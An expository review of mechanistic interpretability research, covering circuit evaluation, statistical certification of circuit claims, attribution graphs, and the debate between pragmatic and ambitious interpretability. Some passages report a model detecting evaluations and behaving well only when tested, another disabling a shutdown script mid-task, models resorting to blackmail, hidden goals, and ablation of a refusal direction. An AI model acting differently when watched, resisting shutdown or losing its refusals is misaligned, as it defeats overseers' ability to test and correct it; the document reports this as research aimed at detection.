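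They then tested what the heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also replaced the signal that reaches the S-inhibition heads. A replacement from sentences with an altered position for the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as disturbing the S-inhibition heads themselves, while one from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. So the signal mostly encodes where the repeated name was rather than which name it was. Merely deleting the heads would not have revealed this.

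The full circuit has 26 heads. Besides the three main groups, it includes heads that help detect the repeat, heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads.

### Is the circuit sufficient, complete and minimal?

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences that contain three different names. They then applied three tests.

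| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Is the circuit sufficient for the task? | It keeps 87% of the model's logit difference (3.10 of 3.56) |
| Completeness | Do the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads? | Yes for random sets and whole groups, but a search found sets that leave them up to 3.09 apart |
| Minimality | Does every part contribute, perhaps only once certain others are gone? | Each contributes at least 1% of the logit difference |

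The completeness test is needed because networks can contain backup components. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who ran only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. A circuit can also pass the sufficiency test without its backups. A smaller version, without the backups or the heads that lower the right answer's logit, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. The researchers then removed random sets of heads and found that the smaller version was incomplete.

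By the same standard, the full circuit is incomplete too. A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference, and the search found similarly large gaps for both versions. The circuit also includes only the 26 heads and not the MLPs, which the researchers did not ablate in these tests. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so those MLPs contribute something the account does not explain.

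The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this on passages in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. Adding a sentence in between that said Mary had a good day raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

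### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on what the researchers substituted for the heads they removed. They used average outputs over sentences with three different names. No name is repeated in those sentences, so the averages contain no information about a repeat, and the circuit has to detect it. Averages over the original sentences would have kept this information and left the circuit with less to compute.

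Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices. Researchers decide:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what to put in their place
- at which tokens to do so
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

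Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all the same choices about how to ablate, and that scores are highly sensitive to those choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe their circuit as a set of connections between attention heads but test it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. This leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads working, including any that the circuit is not supposed to contain.

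The objection shows that an ablation score depends on the test as well as the circuit, so a claim such as "these heads are sufficient" is incomplete until it specifies what happens to the other heads. Ablations can still be informative. Differences between tests can also make two studies look contradictory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines for auditing such experiments, and they note that biologists have a standard for what to report about gene-expression experiments. Researchers who cite biology to justify doing without proofs should probably also accept its reporting standards.

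### Putting error rates on circuits

A score of 87% also doesn't show whether the missing 13% is small enough to ignore, or how much the score would change with another batch of sentences. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces such scores with three statistical tests.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's. If the two are still related, the remainder contains information that matters for the task. The minimality test looks for connections in the circuit whose removal makes no significant difference. None of these tests requires the search through subsets of the circuit that made completeness hard to establish for the 26 heads.

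A circuit will fail the equivalence test if it does slightly worse than the model on nearly every input, however close their averages are, but it can pass if it does much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half. All three tests also need a way to switch parts off, so they deal with chance variation but not with the choices that Miller and colleagues list.

### What it costs to establish a claim

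A researcher who wants an error rate also needs to know how many interventions to run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum number. It defines a *certificate* as a rule for when to stop an experiment and accept a claim. The probability that the rule accepts a false claim must be at most α, whatever the network's real mechanism.

The minimum depends on D\*, the *information distance* from the network's mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

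D\* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

Here θ is the real mechanism and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would falsify the claim. P_θ^a is the distribution of results that intervention a produces under θ, and w_a is the share of trials spent on a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence a single result gives for θ over θ′. D\* is the evidence per trial against the rival mechanism that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter uses the most informative mix of interventions.

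He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α)/D\*

interventions on average, where log is the natural logarithm. For α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01 this is about 300. They also describe a procedure that approaches the minimum as α gets smaller. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. Someone who can only observe outputs is in this position with the first two toy networks for finding the larger of two numbers.

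For circuits, He and colleagues use interchange interventions on the name task. The base and donor prompts differ in which name is repeated, so they have different answers. They replace some heads' outputs at the last word of the base prompt with those from the donor run, and count a success if the model then ranks the donor's answer above the base prompt's. A typical claim is that intervening on some set of at most k heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

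Suppose the best such set succeeds on 94%. The nearest falsifying mechanism is one in which it succeeds on exactly 90%, so

D\* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

and the minimum is about 293 interventions. If the best set succeeds on only 91%, D\* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so claims that are only just true are very expensive to establish.

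Researchers usually measure success on a fixed batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true rate. He and colleagues tried this with claims that were false by half a percentage point, in GPT-2 small and five similar models. Using the simple estimate, they accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A success rate near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points when measured on 100 prompts, six times the half-point difference. Because the researcher tries many sets of heads, a chance overestimate for just one of them is enough for a false claim to be accepted. Using the certificates, they accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials.

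### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the name task, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the candidate sets of heads and a prediction of how many interventions they would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the 80% prediction interval in 89% of cases.

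The success rate is not evidence that most circuit claims are true, because a search had already found promising sets and the researchers registered only claims that had passed a pilot. The audits do show that statistical guarantees are feasible in models far beyond what current compact proofs can handle. They also covered a mechanism of practical importance, the refusal of harmful requests. In five models that refused 65% to 91% of such requests, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing one direction from the residual stream would stop more than 90% of refusals. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests.

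Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes many more interventions, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Excluding all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and excluding all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seeds. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate on the name task. Two of them needed only one head to carry the answer, and four needed two. The other four needed at least three, and in one of these the smallest set that the search found had five. An experiment on one trained model can therefore establish how many heads that model needs, but not how many a model from another run of the same training would need. A theory of training would have to explain this variation.

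### A number is not an account of an algorithm

In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads are enough for the name task, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. The results are compatible because the experiments test different things. The 26 heads have to do the task with all the other heads replaced by averages, whereas the three heads only have to redirect the answer at the last word while the rest of the network runs normally and does most of the computation.

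A certificate therefore supports a claim about a defined quantity, such as the size of the smallest set of heads that passes a particular test on a particular population of prompts, but not the claim that the heads detect a repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. To certify that account, a researcher would have to turn it into predictions about swaps, as causal abstraction does, and set a threshold for how many must be correct. The method of He and colleagues could handle this, since it needs only a series of successes and failures, but a different algorithm might make the same predictions.

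## The view that prediction and use in full-size models are the test

Certifying a complete account of an algorithm takes a lot of work even in GPT-2 small, and some researchers now think complete accounts are the wrong target. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team stopped. On this pragmatic view, an account of a large model is worth believing when someone uses it to predict or change what the model does, even if it leaves most of the model unexplained.

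The team changed its mind partly because of disappointing results. It had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few *features*, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers graded these networks by how closely the sum matched the original activations. The error fell, but it was unclear how low it had to be or what a lower error was good for. The team learned more by trying to use the features. It had expected classifiers built on them to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly did not.

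Nanda's team now suspects that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has had some success with the structure but has made little progress on the heuristics.

### Tasks that test an account

The team asks researchers to pick a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that stands in for a goal involving future ones. It also asks them to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to build something more elaborate only when those fail.

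The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then used a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector during testing, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team concludes that a highly incomplete understanding was enough.

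Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. A simpler test is to derive a prediction from an explanation and check it. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour. It gives little weight to finding that a feature is active on texts about testing and has some causal effect. It would be more impressed if adding a vector made from such texts changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

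Some of the team's successes involve no mechanistic claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning, hypothesised that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time. Nanda and colleagues once thought that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than reading its reasoning and changing the prompt, but they no longer do.

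### A readable stand-in for the model

The most widely used method for tracing steps inside production-size models is more elaborate. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build a *replacement network*, in which sparse, more readable features take over the work of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

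a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU is a rectifier that outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold. The imitation of the MLP's output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where the matrices D are also learned. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features. In the end about a hundred are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it is active.

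Replacement networks imitate the original model only roughly. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement network picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, a figure that Barez and colleagues still cite in their 2026 review. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may be higher.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a *local* version. They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model's run and add a correction at each layer for the features' errors. These corrections guarantee that the local version matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way. The researchers compare the local version to an approximation of a curve near one point, which agrees with the curve there but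 may diverge from it further away.

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and these contributions form the *attribution graph*. The edge from feature s to feature t has strength a_s w_{s→t}, the activation of s times the weight between them. If a feature for a rhyme had activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature for "rabbit", it would contribute 1.5 to that feature's input. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

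The graph has two known gaps. The first is the corrections, which appear as error nodes that have an effect but no explanation. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a comparison of four designs from November 2026, the best design had a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. This score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels through features and avoids error nodes, so more than a third of the influence was still unexplained. The second gap is attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

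### How Claude ends a rhyme

An attribution graph describes the replacement network, so researchers use it to form hypotheses, which they test in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case they gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

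They expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. The graph suggested that it planned ahead. At the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit", and also promoted the word "like" halfway through the line, through features for comparisons.

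Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break, as the graph implied. Suppressing "rabbit" alone changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

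The suppression results are better evidence for planning because suppression interferes with something the model was already doing. Injection shows that the model can write towards a word supplied from outside, but it might do this even if it seldom chose a word in advance itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the replacement network lacked these features or the model had not planned. In a follow-up described in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning, either of which a model could fail to meet. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect which word it writes.

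Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The cases support claims that a mechanism exists, but they are little evidence of how common it is. Other groups can now look for mechanisms themselves. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several have rebuilt the method for open models of about one to four billion parameters.

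### The case for complete explanations

Four days after Nanda's team published its argument, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead overall. A real debugger often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that only someone who knows why a method works has a chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

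Gao disputes the claim that researchers seeking complete explanations lack good feedback. They can test whether a circuit survives causal scrubbing, for example, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room to improve. Researchers have made progress on weaker measures. Gao's team trained new language models to have sparse connections, and explained behaviours about as complex as GPT-2 small's name task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The earlier circuit for the name task has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels.

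One commenter replied that no person could hold in mind all the detail in a large model, and that fully justifying even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter asked how the ambitious side differs from the pragmatic side if it settles for good but fallible arguments. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them more likely to apply to future systems.

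*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) objects to the demand that research be tied to a task. It contrasts the glassmakers of Venice, who made very useful spectacles, with Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and argues only that interpretability already has more than enough of it because researchers enjoy it.

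*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a blunter complaint. Interpretability methods have overhead that simple baselines don't, so if both are graded on the same task, the work that scores well survives whether or not it produced understanding. This is a fair worry about tasks such as building a classifier, but it has less force against the hidden-goal exercise, where the task is to find out what is going on.

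### Can a false explanation be useful?

For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets using a system with the Earth at the centre. Bau recalls that when Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, most philosophers dismissed his system as a calculating trick. Copernicus was right about the Sun, but the philosophers were right that a system can predict well without being true, as the Earth-centred one did.

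The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the same problem. Perhaps subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of the test, and it then behaved as it would in real use. The vector may instead have also contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour directly. Nanda's team mentions this second explanation but doubts it. But Anthropic's researchers also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so stopping those mentions was not enough to produce the behaviour. The difference matters to a developer because the behaviour shows that the model is misaligned only if the first explanation is right.

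Replacement networks can mislead in a similar way. The toy network finds the smaller of two numbers and adds the gap between them. A replacement that computed a + ReLU(b − a) would match it on every input with fewer active units, so a penalty on active features would favour the replacement. The replacement's graph would leave out the step of finding the smaller number, and removing the ReLU(b − a) unit from the original network would not reveal the omission.

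Matching outputs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and finds one kind missing from the smallest. The paper rules out a poor replacement network as the reason the circuit wasn't found, because the replacement matched the model's top choice on 98.7% of tokens. That match makes a poor replacement less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a replacement network can match a model's outputs and still skip a step in its computation.

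The pragmatic side accepts part of this. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they should lie. The two sides disagree on how much a success should count. A successful prediction supports an explanation to the extent that rival explanations predicted something else, and a proxy task does not by itself show what the rivals predict. Sharkey and colleagues, who include both Nanda and Bau, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, using a method that works for unknown reasons does not yet count as understanding, however useful the method is.

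### Small and exact, or large and approximate

Nanda's team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of recommended subjects because they are so far from the most advanced models that a researcher may end up studying quirks. The Alignment Research Center instead favors starting with small models, such as those in AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks. It says the ambitious side has put too little into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding enormously complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone hoping to explain a large model completely should first be able to explain these tiny networks.

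That is a strong argument against expecting complete explanations of large models soon. It doesn't show that methods which work on 432 parameters will work on billions, and it is irrelevant to someone who doesn't want a complete explanation. Gao hopes to work up to larger models in steps, with a fully interpretable GPT-1 revealing recurring patterns that help with GPT-2. But the sparse models behind this hope were built to be readable, and Gao can only guess that the techniques will extend to existing models. Neither Gao nor the Alignment Research Center gives an example of a complete explanation of a small model leading to one of a large model.

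The pragmatic side must also show that results on present models carry over to future ones. Nanda's team found that one of the best ways to extract a model's secrets is to force the first words of its answer, for example "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter expected this to stop working as models become better at noticing the trick, and proposed teaching a current model about the trick to see whether methods that look inside it hold up better.

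## Whether experiments can single out one algorithm

An experiment supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when, under stated assumptions, the data can fit only one value of it. The equivalent question for networks is whether only one explanation can pass a method's tests. People who want proofs and people who rely on experiments disagree most sharply on this question.

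Two explanations of the toy network a − ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) both pass when tested with interchange interventions. In the first, the network starts from a and adds any excess of b over a. In the second, it finds the smaller number and adds the gap between the two. Take a = 2, b = 5 as the base and a = 9, b = 1 as the source. The excess is in the last unit, which is 0 in the source, so copying that unit into the base run should give 2 + 0 = 2, and it does. The gap is the sum of the last two units, which is 8 in the source, so copying both should give 2 + 8 = 10, and it does. The predictions hold for every base and source, so both explanations have perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

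The first explanation is less complete than the second because it leaves out the two units that compute ReLU(a − b) and cancel each other. In a further test, removing the subtracted unit makes the network return 8 for the inputs 5 and 2, which the first explanation gives no reason to expect.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such ties are, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

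They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task in GPT-2 small. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 had perfect accuracy. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, which is often possible in more than one way. For example, a unit whose activation is a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. They kept a reading only if the later units also behaved like gates acting on it. On average, this left about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. The paper's diagram of the same experiment gives only 25, so the larger figure needs some caution.

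They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it might run. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They found 159 placements of these two algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each. This test, which swaps activations, is stricter than measuring a circuit's accuracy, but it did not single out one algorithm either.

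In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so any test has few cases to check, and two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. But a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects large language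 models to be free of the problem has to show why.

In the experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation. A suggested stricter rule also requires an explanation to justify the parts it leaves out. That rule would reject the first explanation of the toy network.

### When the map does the computing

Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in particular units, but the formal definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map of the activations, not only the rotations that researchers usually search for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition nearly empty. If the map can be anything, every algorithm for a task can be aligned with every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions:

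- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Such an alignment can work like a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can assign to each input's activations whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the inverse map must convert the result back into activations. It can use any activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence that the network does.

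Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using invertible neural networks. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. In another experiment, on a network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, the maps reached over 80% before the network had been trained. But accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that simply stores the first item. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the map being too small.

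Restricting the map to a rotation or reflection makes the test somewhat informative again. In the largest Pythia model, these linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The restriction is justified only if models store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Linear maps also occasionally scored higher than the model did, so even they may do part of the task themselves.

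Another safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on one set of names, and it did badly on another. A map that captured how the model represents the order of names should work for any names. Researchers can run this test without knowing in advance whether the representation is linear. However, Sutter and colleagues give no rule for how far a map must generalise to count as a discovery.

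### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm networks use even when they studied the same task and architecture and had full access to the weights. The networks had one hidden layer and combined two *permutations*, or rearrangements, of five items into the single permutation with the same effect. There are 120 such permutations, and therefore 14,400 pairs.

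Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combination of a and b. A candidate answer c then gets the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. With the four-by-four matrices that their main network used, the score is the number of items that return to their original places, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two items the wrong way round scores 2. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the Fourier mechanism.

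Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence. The scores from these matrices, together with a simpler score based on whether a permutation is odd or even, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Ablating the rest of the logits did no harm. The input and output weight tables could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, exactly the number the two representations require. They also reported finding the product matrix in the hidden layer's activations.

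*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication apart from the odd-or-even part. It found neurons that each follow a single item. For example, a neuron might check whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. This happens exactly when the first permutation moves item 1 to some position k and the second moves whatever is at k to position 5. The neuron assigns a different number to each of the five intermediate positions, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the position where the first permutation puts item 1, and subtracts the number for the position from which the second moves an item to 5. If the result is 0, item 1 ends at position 5. If the neuron is active, item 1 does not end there, and the output layer favours permutations that put it elsewhere. Twenty-five such checks,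 one for each pairing of item and position, determine the answer. This explanation is called the coset account because a set of permutations that a neuron treats alike is a *coset*.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not fit the pattern left the accuracy unchanged. They also pointed out that most of the earlier evidence fits their account. The logits would match the matrix scores even if their account were the right one, because under both accounts a candidate scores higher when it sends more items to the same places as the right answer does.

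Stander and colleagues tested their account further with several interventions. In one, they replaced the rectifier with the absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to negative differences as well as positive ones. The networks improved, and Stander and colleagues argued that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm did not predict this.

### What the proofs added

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks cannot use the coset method because 53 is prime, so the numbers from 0 to 52 have no suitable subsets. If the original results supported the coset account specifically, the results here should have been different. The table compares the average accuracies in the two studies.

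| Intervention | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the rectifier with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. The interventions show that the contributions from the two inputs have to cancel in the right places. These tests could have refuted the coset account, but the results support it only weakly, because more than one algorithm requires this cancellation.

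Wu and colleagues then studied the weights again and found how the neurons fit together. In one common type of circuit, all 25 checks use the same five numbers. Let v_k be the number for position k, x the first permutation, y the second and z a candidate answer. Apart from its scale and a constant that is the same for every candidate, the circuit's score for z is

−Σ_i ReLU(v_{x(i)} − v_{y⁻¹(z(i))}),

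where x(i) is the position to which x moves item i, and y⁻¹(z(i)) is the position from which y would have to move it to reach z(i). For the right answer these positions are the same, so every term is 0. For a wrong answer, some of the differences are not 0. But the five differences still add up to 0, because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one difference is therefore positive, and the score is below 0. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate that confuses the items at the first two positions scores −2.

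The coset account did not explain what determines the neurons' numbers. If each check used its own five numbers, the differences would not have to add up to 0, and a wrong answer could tie with the right one. The matrix account did not explain what the rectifiers contribute to the calculation. Both groups had nevertheless described real properties of the neurons, and Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties has the form their account requires. Their account also explains why networks tend to learn one set of four-by-four matrices rather than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons with the favored set and at least 100 with the other.

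Next they tried to turn the explanations into bounds, following *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Under their own explanation, symmetry makes the right answer's lead the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs whose lead exceeds this bound.

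The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every one of the 100 networks. The new account gave an average bound of 50.4%, in about a third of the time it takes to check every pair. Roughly half the networks got a bound near 100%, and most of the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account, for instance because they did not share the five numbers. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. They give no separate figure for the matrix account, but report that they could get no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

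The proofs therefore showed that the new account was complete enough to guarantee good performance in about half the networks, which the interventions had not shown for any account. The failed proofs also led the researchers to networks they did not understand. Checking for the properties that the two earlier groups reported would not have revealed this gap in understanding, because all 100 networks had those properties.

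The proofs did not refute the coset account, since a poor bound may result from a weak proof rather than a wrong account. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They suggest that interventions, by contrast, may be better at refuting an explanation than at supporting it. The new account came from inspecting the weights, and the proofs were used to evaluate it.

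### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has produced a similar dispute. Trained networks place each input number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the *clock* mechanism, the network adds the two inputs' angles to get the point for their sum. In the *pizza* mechanism, it takes the midpoint between the two inputs' points. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pizza mechanism. According to McCracken and colleagues, that paper showed that training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns, and that one network can contain both.

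An experiment can distinguish the two mechanisms. For numbers modulo p, the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle depends on the difference between the inputs and equals |cos(π(a − b)/p)|. With p = 12, the midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the sums are 6 and 0. A clock network could distinguish these pairs using only this circle, but a pizza network could not. Pizza networks therefore need several circles with different frequencies, and the strength of the signal on any one circle should vary with a − b.

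McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ but argue that they carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare clocks and pizzas to versions of a search program that store their data differently. Neurons from clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs look alike once the numbers are reordered to give every neuron's wave a frequency of 1. Each first-layer neuron is active on a group of numbers that includes the right answer, and the network combines groups from several frequencies to narrow the answer down. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets and regard the coset circuits for permutations as consistent with their scheme.

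Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes. Researchers can agree on whether a particular network's signal varies with a − b without settling that definition, and a claim about the mechanism is easier to test when it is stated in terms of what the signal varies with.

### Stating assumptions and adding tests

In their May 2026 audit of interpretability papers, Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification". An explanation can score well on a test that several other explanations would also have passed. They want any paper with a causal claim to say how its experiment singles out the mechanism, list the assumptions this requires, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if they were false. Economists already expect this of one another, and although it hasn't ended their disputes, it gives critics specific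 claims to challenge.

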